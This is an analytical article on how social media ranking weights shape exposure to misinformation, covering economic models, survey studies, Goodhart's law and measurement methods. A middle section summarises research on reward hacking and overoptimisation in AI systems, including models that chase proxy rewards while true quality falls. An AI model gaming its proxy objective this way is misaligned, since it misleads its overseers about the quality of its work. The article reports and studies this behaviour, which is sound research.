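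In the model as it stands, the platform's response to the tax would switch abruptly at τ = 1. Each person clicks on exactly one item, so the number of clicks is fixed at N and total engagement is N + H(η). After tax the platform gets N + (1 − τ)H(η). If τ is less than 1, the platform still gains from each highlight and sets η as high as it can, so a small tax would raise revenue without improving the feed. Once τ is more than 1, each highlight loses the platform money, and it sets η to zero. For a moderate tax to produce a moderate change, the platform's profit would have to depend on something else, such as a falling return to each additional highlight.

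A flat tax would also penalise likes and shares that help people find good information. The paper therefore suggests taxing engagement with particular subjects, such as politics and health, or taxing the kinds of engagement most closely associated with misinformation more heavily. Taxing by subject would require somebody to classify posts, although that is easier than judging whether they are true. The platform could also respond by personalising feeds more, which in the model increases engagement and polarisation but has little effect on misinformation.

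### Survey evidence from Italy and the United States

To test the model, Germano and colleagues treat Facebook's 2018 ranking change as an increase in η. They use a method called difference-in-differences, comparing how much two groups' answers to political surveys changed from before the new ranking to after it. If both groups' answers would have changed by the same amount without the new ranking, the difference between their changes is its effect.

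The Italian data come from 26,558 interviews by the polling company Ipsos between June 2017 and June 2018. The study compared people who used the internet to form political opinions with people who didn't. It counted anyone who chose "left", "right" or one of the extremes as non-moderate, and anyone who chose the centre, centre-left or centre-right as moderate. In the analysis with the most controls, the share of non-moderates rose by 4.6 percentage points more in the first group than in the second after Facebook's change. The average share before the change was 36%.

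A second measure, affective polarisation, compared how warmly people felt towards their own side and towards its opponents. It rose by 0.067 more among internet users. The article describes this as around 0.9 of a standard deviation, but the standard deviation in its table is 0.57, so the effect is small, at about 0.12 standard deviations.

The comparison uses internet use as a stand-in for Facebook use, because the survey did not ask about Facebook. About 60% of Italians used Facebook at the time, so many of the internet users would have been on it, but they also saw plenty of other websites. Italy also held a general election in March 2018, and the effect on non-moderate views became statistically significant from the third month after the change, around the time of the election or just after it. The effect was similar when the researchers left out January to March and added data up to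 December. That check deals with the campaign, but the election result could have kept affecting people who followed politics online.

The US data come from six waves of Pew Research Center surveys between January 2016 and July 2019, with 11,234 responses, and identify Facebook users directly. The comparison group used other social media, and the outcome was whether people called themselves very liberal or very conservative. Overall, an average of 19% did, and the share rose by 7.2 percentage points more among Facebook users than in the comparison group. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1 to 14 points, and in one of the four versions of the analysis it is not significant even at the 10% level.

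With only three waves before the change, it is hard to tell whether the groups had been moving in parallel. Facebook users also started out about five points less likely than the comparison group to hold these strong positions, so some of the later increase could reflect the two groups becoming more alike for other reasons.

Neither survey measured misinformation, so the results don't directly test whether a higher weight on highlights made people see more false claims. They do fit the model's prediction about polarisation, and a similar pattern in two countries makes coincidence somewhat less likely. But Facebook also changed how much it counted interactions between strangers, so the surveys can't isolate the effect of the weights even on polarisation.

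### Do engaging posts tend to be worse?

The most engaging posts are likely to be false more often than average, because a publisher willing to lie has more headlines to choose from when looking for the most attractive one. But a ranking team needs to know whether this happens on its own platform, and for which reactions.

In a leaked 2019 analysis, a Facebook data scientist compared predicted engagement with the company's internal measure of quality and found that low-quality content had significantly higher predicted engagement. The analysis is unusually relevant because it used the predictions that go into a scoring rule. How to interpret it depends on which posts it covered. If Facebook was demoting low-quality posts, the ones that still reached people would mostly have had very high predicted engagement. Quality and predicted engagement would then be negatively related among the posts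 people saw, even if they were unrelated among all available posts.

This would make the analysis a poor guide to whether people prefer bad content. It would be less of a problem for forecasting the effect of a small change in weights, because the formula already counts posts in proportion to how often people see them. For a large change, the posts that the current ranking hides would matter more.

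Outside researchers usually have to work with recorded reactions. Li and Gao cite a 2021 study in which misinformation sources on Facebook drew disproportionate engagement for their number of followers. Engagement per follower partly reflects the ranking, because a publisher whose posts Facebook shows more widely will get more reactions with the same number of followers.

The lesson from Facebook's comment weight may not carry over to X. Li and Gao's data suggest that low-credibility posts on X don't necessarily get more engagement overall, and that replies make up a smaller share of their engagement (33%, against 46% for high-credibility posts with the same total). A higher weight on replies should therefore favour credible sources there, but by August 2026 X had cut the weight from 13.5 to 5.0. If the other weights had stayed the same, the formula would predict a larger share of exposure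 for low-credibility posts.

*Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (2025) found that misinformation rated as moderately or highly harmful got fewer likes but more reposts than less harmful misinformation. Moving weight from likes to reposts could therefore make the misinformation in a feed more harmful without changing its overall share. A yes-or-no label for m would not reflect that change, but an engineer could use a harm score instead, and the covariance formula would work the same way.

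The number of comments can also mislead because people often comment on a false post to say that it is false. *Social Correction on Social Media* (2025) describes this as one of the two main ways in which users correct misinformation, the other being to write their own posts. A scoring rule that rewards every comment gives the false post more exposure each time someone is likely to dispute it. The new readers may also see the correction, and people use other users' comments to judge credibility. The effect on what people believe could therefore be smaller than the effect on what they see, but M measures only exposure.

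The relationship between engagement and accuracy can also change with the news. *Measuring the co-evolution of online engagement with (mis)information and its visibility* (2025) analysed more than 100 million retweets about COVID-19 over three years. Accounts sharing factual content gained followers in rapid bursts during major events such as vaccine rollouts, while those sharing misleading content tended to grow faster at other times. Follower growth is only loosely related to the predicted reactions in a scoring rule, but the pattern is a reason not to estimate the covariance from a single week. A team that sampled during a vaccine rollout might conclude that a new weight was safe, then launch it in a quieter month when misleading accounts were doing better.

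## Why the harm can grow as one objective is pushed harder

The covariance formula predicts the effect of a small change in weights, but platforms seldom stop at one small change. When raising an objective's weight goes well, the obvious next step is to raise it again, and the fifth increase may have quite different side effects from the first.

### Ten slots

Suppose that a feed has ten slots to divide between engaging posts, e, and accurate posts, a, and that no post is both. The true value of the feed is

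V = ln e + ln a

Because of the logarithms, each additional post of either kind is worth less than the one before. The platform measures e but not V. The numbers are averages over many sessions, so they don't have to be whole.

| Engaging posts (e) | Accurate posts (a) | True value (V) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 2.20 |
| 3 | 7 | 3.04 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.22 |
| 7 | 3 | 3.04 |
| 9 | 1 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | -0.01 |

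Each of the first four slots that the platform gives to engaging posts improves the feed. The next four undo all of that gain, and the last 0.9 of a slot makes the feed worse by more than twice the gain from the first four. Early improvement therefore does not show that further optimisation is safe.

The first four gains in V shrink from 0.58 to 0.27, 0.13 and 0.04. This is a warning sign, but only a team that measures V would see it, because e increases by the same amount every time.

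### Rewarding the task that is easy to measure

Economists studied a similar problem in the design of pay. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) discusses a proposal to pay teachers according to their students' test scores. Opponents argued that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

In the model, a worker divides effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one, and the employer pays a bonus of α per unit of measured performance. Let B₁ be the value to the employer of a little more effort on the measured task, and B₂ the same for the unmeasured task. If the worker doesn't mind risk and puts some effort into both tasks, the best bonus is

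α = B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂

Here C₁₂ is how much the cost of extra effort on one task rises when the worker does more of the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the cost of extra effort on the unmeasured task rises as the worker does more of it. If the tasks compete for the worker's time, C₁₂ is positive and the employer should pay a smaller bonus than B₁. If doing one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the bonus should be larger than B₁.

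In the most extreme result, a builder is renovating a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail, and a job done without any care is worth nothing. The builder is willing to work a certain number of hours for a flat fee and doesn't mind how those hours are divided between speed and care. With any bonus for speed, the builder would put all their effort into speed, so the best bonus is zero.

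Feed slots are like the builder's hours, and the weight on engagement is like the bonus. But a builder on a flat fee will still work carefully if asked, whereas removing engagement from a scoring rule doesn't make it select accurate posts. The result therefore supports a moderate weight on engagement more than it supports no weight.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also recommend giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another. A platform can do this by setting up a separate team to work on misinformation, but both teams' decisions still affect what fills the same ten slots, so the conflict remains.

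### A theorem about omitted values

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model a machine that optimises an incomplete objective indefinitely. People care about L attributes of the world, and their utility increases with each one, but limited resources prevent all the attributes from being high at once. The designer gives the machine a proxy that covers only some of these attributes, and the machine gradually changes the world until the proxy is as high as it can go.

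The main example is a content recommendation system whose designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four. The sum of their squares can't exceed 100, a limit that represents users' limited attention and the limited space on the screen. Diversity and well-being are harder to measure, so the designer leaves them out of the proxy that the system optimises. In the simulation, utility rises at first, levels off and then falls. It eventually falls whichever two attributes the proxy includes.

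The best possible feed scores 5 on each of the four attributes, for a total of 20. If no attribute can go below zero, pushing only revenue and engagement quality as far as possible gives about 7.1 on each of them and zero on the two omitted attributes, for a total of 14.1.

The paper first proves that if the process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. Otherwise the machine could lower one further and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the proxy. This isn't always bad, since the minimum may be tolerable.

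The main theorem gives two conditions under which optimising an incomplete proxy eventually takes utility below any given level, however low. It applies to any fixed proxy that increases with the attributes it includes. First, for every level of utility u, the set of states that are both possible and at least as good as u must be compact. Loosely, this means that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. Compactness is necessary for this guarantee. Without it, a machine can maximise at least one incomplete proxy without utility falling permanently below some level.

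The ten-slot feed meets these conditions because ln a falls without limit as a approaches zero. But if two of the slots always had to hold accurate posts, the platform could push e no further than 8, where V is 2.77, still above its starting value of 2.20. So the damage from an incomplete objective depends heavily on how far the omitted value can fall. The theorem guarantees only that harm comes eventually, which could be long after a platform would have stopped.

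### Remedies in the model

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a designer can avoid this outcome if utility has diminishing returns and the resource limit is suitably smooth. One way is to forbid the machine to change any attribute omitted from the proxy, so that every gain in the proxy is a real gain. In the ten-slot feed, this would hold a at 9 and leave no room to raise e. The rule would help only if some slots held posts that were neither engaging nor accurate. It is also hard to apply when many attributes are omitted and nobody has listed them.

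Another way to limit the harm is to revise the proxy at regular intervals. At each review, the designer includes the attributes with the greatest sensitivity. An attribute's sensitivity is the additional utility it gives per unit of resources. In the ten-slot feed, the sensitivities are 1/e and 1/a. At e = 1 they are 1 and 0.11, so the designer should promote engaging posts. At e = 5 they are equal, so the designer should stop.

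This works only if the machine makes small changes between reviews and lowers the attributes left out of the proxy only when doing so raises the proxy. If it might also lower them without raising the proxy, the safest choice is to switch it off immediately.

Combining the two methods leads to the best possible state over repeated reviews. At each review, the designer includes the most and least sensitive attributes in the proxy and holds all the others constant.

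A platform can revise its proxy without checking every post. The ranking system needs a number for each post within about a second, but the designer needs only an occasional estimate of how much an extra accurate post is worth compared with an extra engaging one. The platform could have people check a sample of posts each month. It may be harder to persuade managers to change an objective that is still producing good figures.

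### Four kinds of Goodhart failure

Goodhart's law is usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The economist Charles Goodhart's original 1975 version was that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when someone relies on it for control. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this can happen: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

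Regressional failure happens when a proxy equals the true value plus random error. Suppose a platform predicts how worthwhile a user will find each post, and its errors vary as much as the true values do. If both follow a normal distribution, a post predicted to be 2 points better than average will on average be only 1 point better. Posts at the top of the feed will tend to be less worthwhile than predicted, because some of them got there by luck, but they will still be better on average than the posts ranked below them. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) points out that this kind of failure makes true value rise more slowly than the proxy but can't make it fall.

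In extremal failure, the proxy works over the usual range and fails outside it. A post with fifty comments may well have started a better conversation than a post with five, but a post with fifty thousand may have started a hostile argument. A ranking that favours comments picks out the extreme cases, about which the platform has the least data. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and argues that it is harder to anticipate than regressional failure because behaviour can change sharply.

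Causal failure occurs when someone raises a proxy that is correlated with the value but doesn't produce it. Close friends comment on each other's posts, but prompting strangers to comment won't make them close friends. The essay *Goodhart Taxonomy* suggests checking whether the problem disappears when you select cases where the proxy is already high instead of intervening to raise it. Showing people more posts that their friends are already discussing would avoid the problem, but adding a button that inserts a ready-made comment would not.

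At Facebook, comments were supposed to be a means to closer relationships. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives an example of an agent that receives a reward, even a small one, for reaching an intermediate goal. If the agent fully optimises its reward function, it stays at the intermediate goal, because going on to the final goal would mean a long period without reward.

In adversarial failure, people who know the proxy exploit it, as when a Page owner asks readers to type "amen" in the comments.

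The ten-slot feed is closest to extremal failure, because true value rises with e up to 5 and falls as e increases further. The kind of failure matters because more data can reduce the random errors behind regressional failure, but no amount of data about comments will show whether posts are true.

### Measured curves

AI developers have measured how true value changes as optimisation gets stronger. Their experiments use reward models, which learn from people's choices between pairs of answers to predict which answers people will prefer. Developers use these predictions to train chatbots. The predictions are learned proxies for what people value, like a feed's predictions of likes and comments.

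Human judgements are expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a large reward model in place of people and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They trained smaller proxy models on the large model's choices and optimised a chatbot's answers against these proxies in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the chatbot writes n answers and the proxy selects the one it scores highest. In reinforcement learning, training changes the chatbot itself so that its answers get higher proxy scores.

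In both cases the gold score rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the answers have moved from those of the original chatbot. The gold score, R, followed these formulas:

Best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

Here α reflects the initial benefit of optimisation and β how strongly the proxy's faults reduce the score. With best-of-n, the score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at exactly twice that distance, d = α/β. With reinforcement learning, the whole gain is gone at about 2.7 times the distance to the peak. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

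A feed also works somewhat like best-of-n sampling, since it picks a few posts from a thousand or more candidates. This suggests that a platform could optimise harder without changing the weights, by considering more candidates or predicting engagement more accurately.

Larger proxy models and more training data led to better gold scores. A penalty for moving away from the original chatbot had much the same effect as stopping early. Gao and colleagues also calculated that covering the same distance in k rounds, with the proxy retrained on new preferences between rounds, would add βd log k to the final score if α and β stayed the same. Platforms already retrain their prediction models on new reactions, but this benefit wouldn't extend to accuracy.

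The 2022 experiments didn't establish how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a formula for this and tested it with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. The achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons in the training data and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. Increasing K helps until it reaches about log M, after which the developer risks overoptimising. The experiments went from 600 comparisons to 300,000. By this rough formula, having 500 times as much data only doubles the safe amount of optimisation and raises the achievable gain by about 40%. The fit was very good, although for the smallest proxy model a plain logarithm fitted almost as well as its square root.

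Similar curves have appeared with other methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the 2022 formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that don't train a separate reward model. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the proxy was a score for meeting a list of written criteria, and the gold score came from a different set of questions. On medical questions, the gold score peaked at 31.2% after about 240 training steps and then fell, while the proxy kept rising to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

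Sometimes performance shows no early improvement. *Better Call Reward* (2026) tested a legal reasoning model on 84 questions at three early points in training. Its accuracy fell from 50% to 44% to 33% as the proxy reward rose. Over the whole run, the answers grew by an average of 86 words and included more citations and legal jargon, so they looked more like a lawyer's work as they became less accurate.

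Recommendation systems provide less evidence. *Reinforced Preference Optimization for Recommendation* (2025) trained product recommenders on Amazon data using several rewards. A simple rule-based reward tracked the quality of the top ten recommendations, but rewards based on the meaning of items or on patterns in what users chose did not.

A decline can occur even when the objective is sound. *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (2026) studied recommenders that became worse at retrieving the right items after reinforcement learning. The paper proves that an ideal version of the objective could not have reduced the hit rate. It attributes the decline to errors in how training estimates the objective, which arise partly because each user history supplies only one recorded choice. Better estimation could fix this kind of problem without changing the objective.

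These experiments show that the rise and fall in the ten-slot example also occurs in real systems, but none of them measured misinformation in a feed. A platform can't use α and β for a chatbot to work out where its own peak is.

### When pushing harder does no harm

Researchers disagree about how general the pattern is. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that improvement followed by decline is inevitable for a broad class of methods that select among finished answers. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes research that found other possibilities, including steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by improvement. It gives the example of a proxy that overstates the true value of everything by the same amount. This proxy still ranks everything correctly, so optimising it does no damage.

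The size of the largest errors matters too. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it is harmful. Which form applies depends on how often the gap between the measure and the goal is very large. Harm is more likely when the gap has a long-tailed distribution, in which enormous values are rare but not negligible. A few Facebook posts have had enormous scores, which suggests that long tails are a realistic worry for feeds, although a high score isn't necessarily an error.

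Optimising an objective lightly is often beneficial even when optimising it strongly would be disastrous. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a version of this for very capable AI agents. Under its assumptions, an agent that fully optimises a fixed, imperfect objective tends to cause a catastrophe, but limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount produces valuable outcomes. A ranking system that chooses among existing posts is a much weaker optimiser than these agents.

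It is hard to know when optimisation has stopped being light. In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), researchers trained agents on nine faulty proxies. Some but not all of the proxies reduced the true reward. In certain cases the agents' behaviour changed suddenly as the models became more capable, which means that a smooth trend to date offers limited reassurance.

Pushing engagement is also safer if engaging posts tend to be accurate. Suppose that half of the engaging posts in the ten-slot feed are also accurate. The number of accurate posts is then 10 − e/2, and true value rises until e = 10, where it reaches 3.91. If only a fifth are accurate, value peaks at e = 6.25. Holmstrom and Milgrom similarly recommend a larger bonus when doing one task makes the other easier. Ranking for replies on X may be an example, since credible sources there get a larger share of their engagement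 from replies. But a platform shouldn't assume that the overlap is constant, because the most engaging posts may be accurate less often than moderately engaging ones.

A small supply of false posts limits the harm. If a user's friends and groups have shared only one false post today, a ranking system can move it to the top but can't fill the feed with it. Untrustworthy sources made up so little of the average Facebook feed in 2020 that many users may have been in this position.

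A ranking algorithm can show a user only as many false posts as there are among the candidates for that user's feed. This limit is much higher than average for users whose groups constantly share false stories. It also rises for everyone if the platform starts recommending posts from strangers, because the candidates then include false posts from far outside the user's own network. Authors may also write more false posts once they learn that such posts do well.

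## Measuring how much misinformation people are shown

To use the covariance formula, a platform needs to label each post as misinformation or not. It needs the same labels after a launch to check whether people saw more misinformation than before. The answer depends on what the platform labels, how it counts exposure and how often its labels are wrong.

### Labelling claims or sources

A platform can label individual claims by asking fact-checkers to investigate stories and using software to find other posts that repeat them. The software applies most of the labels. Misinformation researcher Marian-Andrei Rizoiu writes on the University of Technology Sydney's website that Meta's partners published roughly 300 US fact-checks in January 2020, and that matching software applied verdicts like these to about 180 million pieces of content that year. False posts that the fact-checkers and the software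 both miss get no label.

Outside researchers have trouble finding enough labelled claims. Fernández, Bellogín and Cantador (2021), in *Analysing the Effect of Recommendation Algorithms on the Amplification of Misinformation*, merged four collections of fact-checks into a list of 59,525 false claims. They then searched for these claims in up to 3,200 tweets from each of 6,884 people and found at most 15 matches per person, even though everyone had been chosen for having posted or retweeted a false claim about COVID-19.

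Labelling sources is much quicker than labelling individual posts. Once someone has rated a publisher, every post that links to it has a label, even if the post is only a minute old. Li and Gao used source labels in their simulation of X for this reason. But Budak, Nyhan and colleagues (2024) point out in *Misunderstanding the harms of online misinformation* that source labels can overstate exposure to false content, while gaps in fact-checking can make it look lower than it is.

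For someone changing a ranking, source labels have a further drawback. Suppose a new scoring rule favours each publisher's most sensational stories without changing how often people see each publisher. With invented numbers for 1,000 views:

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Views of low-credibility sources | 20 | 20 |
| False posts among those views | 6 | 12 |
| Views of false posts from other publishers | 9 | 12 |
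| True share of misinformation | 1.5% | 2.4% |
| Share according to source labels | 2.0% | 2.0% |
| Share according to fact-checks that catch a third of false posts | 0.5% | 0.8% |

The source labels miss the whole increase. The fact-checks greatly underestimate the amount of misinformation shown but measure its proportional increase correctly, as long as they keep catching a third of false posts. A platform could use source labels for daily monitoring and have people check the claims in a random sample of views before and after a launch.

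### Views, shares and denominators

The simplest measure of exposure is the number of times people saw misinformation. On a large platform this number is nearly always alarming. Budak and colleagues mention a deceptively edited video of Joe Biden that drew more than 17 million views across social media in 2020. For comparison, the 20 most viewed posts on Facebook in the United States in the first quarter of 2023 had 776.3 million views, only 0.04% of all views. The total was therefore roughly 1.9 trillion, so even if only 0.1% of them had been views of misinformation, that would have been almost two billion in three months.

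The count and the share can move in opposite directions. If a launch leads people to view 20% more posts and 10% more misinformation, the count rises, but a share that started at 1% falls to 0.92%. The share better reflects what the ranking selects, while the count is closer to the total potential harm. Changes designed to increase engagement often lengthen sessions, so a team testing one should look at both measures.

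The share of misinformation people see also depends on whether it is measured against news or against everything they view. Budak and colleagues cite research in which 490 untrustworthy websites made up 5.9% of Americans' visits to news sites around the 2016 election. Another study, which included television, found that fake news websites made up 0.1% of Americans' media diet. The two kinds of share can move in opposite directions when a platform changes how much news it shows. If Facebook halves the amount of news in its feed and cuts untrustworthy news by only a third, misinformation falls as a share of all views but rises as a share of news.

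Engagement data is easier to get than data on views, but it is a poor substitute. In one US study that Budak and colleagues cite, fake news sites received 7.0% of clicks on links that people had shared publicly at least 100 times, but 2.5% of clicks in representative data. People choose what to share partly with an audience in mind, and much of what they read leaves no public record.

### When the average stays still

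Misinformation reaches some people far more than others. Budak and colleagues report that 1% of Twitter users accounted for 80% of exposures to links from dubious websites around the 2016 US election. Average exposure can therefore hide a large change among the people who see the most misinformation.

Imagine 100 users who each see 1,000 posts a month. Ten of them belong to groups that constantly share false stories. A new ranking shows fewer false posts to everyone else and more to these ten:

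| False posts seen in a month | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| By each of the 90 lightly exposed users | 5 | 1 |
| By each of the 10 heavily exposed users | 100 | 136 |
| Average per user | 14.5 | 14.5 |
| Median user | 5 | 1 |
| Number of users who see more than 50 | 10 | 10 |
| Number of users who see more than 120 | 0 | 10 |

The average doesn't change, and the median looks like an improvement. Counting users above a threshold reveals the problem only if the threshold is between 100 and 136. Reporting several percentiles, such as the 50th, 90th and 99th, is safer.

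A team can also group users by how much misinformation they saw before the launch and follow each group. It then needs a control group that stays on the old ranking, because people who saw an unusually large amount one month tend to see less the next month anyway.

### Facebook and Instagram in 2020

In July 2026, Bergeron-Boutin, Nyhan and colleagues published *Untrustworthy sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020*, with measurements covering all active US adults on the two platforms. They combined the two kinds of label by counting a Page, group, account or website as untrustworthy once Meta's fact-checking partners had twice found it posting false claims.

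Rizoiu reports figures from 231 million Facebook accounts and 200 million Instagram accounts. Untrustworthy sources supplied 1.1% of what the median Facebook user saw and 0.1% of what the median Instagram user saw. But 23% of Facebook users, about 53 million accounts, received nearly 80% of the content from these sources. The average account in that group therefore saw about 13 times as much of this content as the average account outside the group. For the most exposed 2.5% of users, untrustworthy sources supplied roughly 60% of the political and social content they saw from Pages and groups.

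The median of 1.1% is well below the 2.6% average in the experiment that removed reshares. You would expect a lower median if a minority of users pull the average up, although that experiment covered only people who had agreed to take part.

The researchers also ran their own experiment on nearly 16,000 consenting users. For three months around the 2020 election, they removed posts by untrustworthy sources from the feeds of half of them, which cut exposure to these sources in their feeds by about 70% on both platforms. On each platform they measured ten outcomes, such as whether people believed false claims, how well they told these from true ones, how polarised they were and how much they trusted the media. They found no measurable effects, even among people who had seen a lot of this content beforehand, although the estimates for that group were less precise.

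Rizoiu calls the study good science but criticises how it defined misinformation. The study measured exposure to repeat offenders that fact-checkers had detected, which leaves out false posts from everyone else. He cites an estimate that unflagged misleading content about COVID vaccines had 46 times the total impact of the content that fact-checkers flagged. That estimate covers only one subject and measures impact rather than views. State-backed influence operations can also stay below the two-strike threshold by rotating their accounts.

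These omissions don't necessarily make 1.1% an underestimate of false content, because the figure also includes accurate posts from untrustworthy sources. But they may make exposure look more concentrated than it is. The study would have counted a mainstream newspaper as trustworthy, and a misleading story from one probably reaches a broader audience than a misleading story from a fringe Page.

The timing is also a problem because Meta's 63 emergency election changes applied to the control group too. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, estimated from a separate dataset that the untrustworthy share of news views fell by around 24% from 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021. If exposure in the control group fell by the same proportion, removing 70% of the remaining untrustworthy news removed only 53% of the amount in an ordinary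 feed (0.70 × 0.76).

That calculation is rough, because Bagchi and colleagues were re-examining the chronological-feed experiment and rated news publishers instead of counting fact-checkers' verdicts. The emergency changes also came partway through. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes another experiment in the same project, which ran from 24 September to 23 December. If the 2026 study used the same dates, the changes affected a little over half of it, which would have weakened the test without making it worthless.

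Nobody can now repeat the experiment in the same form in the United States, because Meta's fact-checking programme there ended in April 2025. Rizoiu quotes the study's acknowledgement that the intervention "is no longer possible" there.

### Exposure and harm

The experiment removed only about three of the 250 posts that a Facebook user saw each day, and tested whether three months of this would shift attitudes that people had developed over decades. Its null result therefore does not show that seeing misinformation does little harm.

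Magdalena Wojcieszak, one of the researchers, offers another explanation in the University of Warsaw's *content exposure on social media*. She argues that people who encounter such content already hold strong views, which may lead them to seek it out. If so, removing it from their feeds probably wouldn't change their minds. It might still affect what a few of them do, but a survey of average attitudes would be unlikely to detect that. Budak and colleagues think the risk of real-world harm is greatest among the most exposed users, so they want platforms held accountable for what those users see.

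Evidence from people's ordinary use of social media also points to small effects on beliefs. In *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, Li, Bond and colleagues (2026) surveyed one panel of Americans five times during the 2020 election campaign and its aftermath, and a second panel seven times during the COVID-19 pandemic. Before each survey, they picked true and false stories that had recently drawn a lot of engagement, and asked participants to judge a claim from each. Participants' ability to tell true claims from false ones averaged around 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

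The researchers also had tracking data from the devices of 624 people in the election panel and 1,010 in the pandemic panel. They compared each person's scores with their use of Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and Instagram shortly before each survey. In the tracking data, use of none of the four platforms was significantly associated with the scores. People who reported using YouTube more scored slightly better in both panels, as did those who reported using Twitter more during the pandemic.

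This is good evidence against the idea that time on social media makes most people noticeably worse at recognising false stories. We can learn much less from it about exposure to misinformation, which the study didn't measure. Two people can each spend an hour a day on Facebook and see very different amounts of misinformation. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship might differ among the small number of people who consume most of the false information online.

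Other studies have found small effects. *Social media's contribution to political misperceptions in U.S. Presidential elections* (Garrett, 2019) found that social media use slightly increased false beliefs about Barack Obama in 2012, mostly among strong partisans. Li and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment in which people who stopped using Facebook knew less about current events but became somewhat better at telling true claims from false ones.

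A ranking team shouldn't assume that a 5% increase in exposure means a 5% increase in false beliefs. Exposure is still worth measuring, because a ranking change affects it directly and a team can observe it within days. Clementson (2026) argues in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* that surveys of users' beliefs would also miss any effect on what authors choose to post.

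### Correcting for classifier errors

Fact-checkers can't examine every post, so a platform may estimate exposure with a classifier, a model that flags posts it predicts are misinformation. Two numbers describe its errors: sensitivity, the proportion of misinformation it flags, and specificity, the proportion of other posts it doesn't flag.

Let p be the true share of misinformation. The classifier flags a share p × sensitivity of all posts correctly and a share (1 − p) × (1 − specificity) by mistake. The observed share is the sum of the two:

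observed = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for p gives

p = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the classifier flags 3% of views, with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 99%. The true share of misinformation is then (0.03 − 0.01)/(0.80 − 0.01), or about 2.5%. Out of 10,000 views, about 253 are of misinformation, and the classifier catches roughly 203 of them. It also wrongly flags about 97 of the other 9,747. Almost a third of its flags are mistakes, despite the 99% specificity, because views of accurate posts far outnumber views of misinformation.

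Now suppose a launch changes the mix of posts and specificity falls to 98.5%. The observed share rises to about 3.5%, although people see exactly as much misinformation as before. Applying the old correction gives 3.1%, which looks like an increase of about a quarter in the true share. This is more misleading than the uncorrected figure, which rose by only a sixth.

Specificity can fall like this without any change to the classifier. For example, a classifier might wrongly flag 5% of accurate political posts but only 0.5% of other accurate posts. If politics makes up one-ninth of accurate posts, specificity is 99%. If a new ranking doubles that share to two-ninths, specificity falls to 98.5%. Giving more weight to comments could easily increase the share of political posts in this way, since people argue about politics.

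The opposite error is more dangerous. If the new ranking favours false posts that the classifier often misses, such as videos, the classifier's sensitivity might fall from 80% to 60%. If the observed share then stayed at 3%, the true share would have risen from 2.5% to 3.4%.

To avoid both mistakes, a team can have people check random samples of views from the old and new rankings, then estimate the classifier's sensitivity and specificity separately for each ranking. Sampling views instead of posts weights each error by how often the post was seen. The samples need to be large, because 1,000 random views would include only about 25 views of misinformation. Specificity needs particular care, because if it were really 97%, the classifier would flag 3% of views in a feed with no misinformation.

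### Metrics in simulation studies

Researchers without access to a platform have often compared recommendation algorithms in simulations. Fernández and colleagues proposed three metrics for this in 2021:

- Misinformation count is the share of a user's recommendations that are misinformation.
- Misinformation ratio difference is the share of misinformation in a user's history minus its share in that user's recommendations, averaged over users.
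- Misinformation Gini measures how evenly an algorithm spreads its recommendations over the available false items.

The researchers tested the metrics on their Twitter data. When they adjusted the data so that misinformation made up at least a fifth of every user's history, an algorithm that recommended the most popular items spread the most misinformation. In the unadjusted data, false items were not popular enough for this to happen. The result depended heavily on how much misinformation the researchers put into the simulation.

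The Gini metric showed that the popularity algorithm kept recommending the same few false items, while another method, matrix factorisation, recommended a wider range. But the metric measures concentration among items, not users, so it wouldn't show whether a small group of users was seeing most of the misinformation.

*Agent-Based Exploration of Recommendation Systems in Misinformation Propagation* (Jakobsen, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2025) reuses the first two metrics in a simulated network of 200 users. It reverses the sign of the ratio difference and compares recommendations with the total amount of misinformation instead of each user's history. If misinformation makes up 10% of both the history and the total, but 15% of recommendations, the 2021 version gives −0.05 and the 2025 version gives +0.05.

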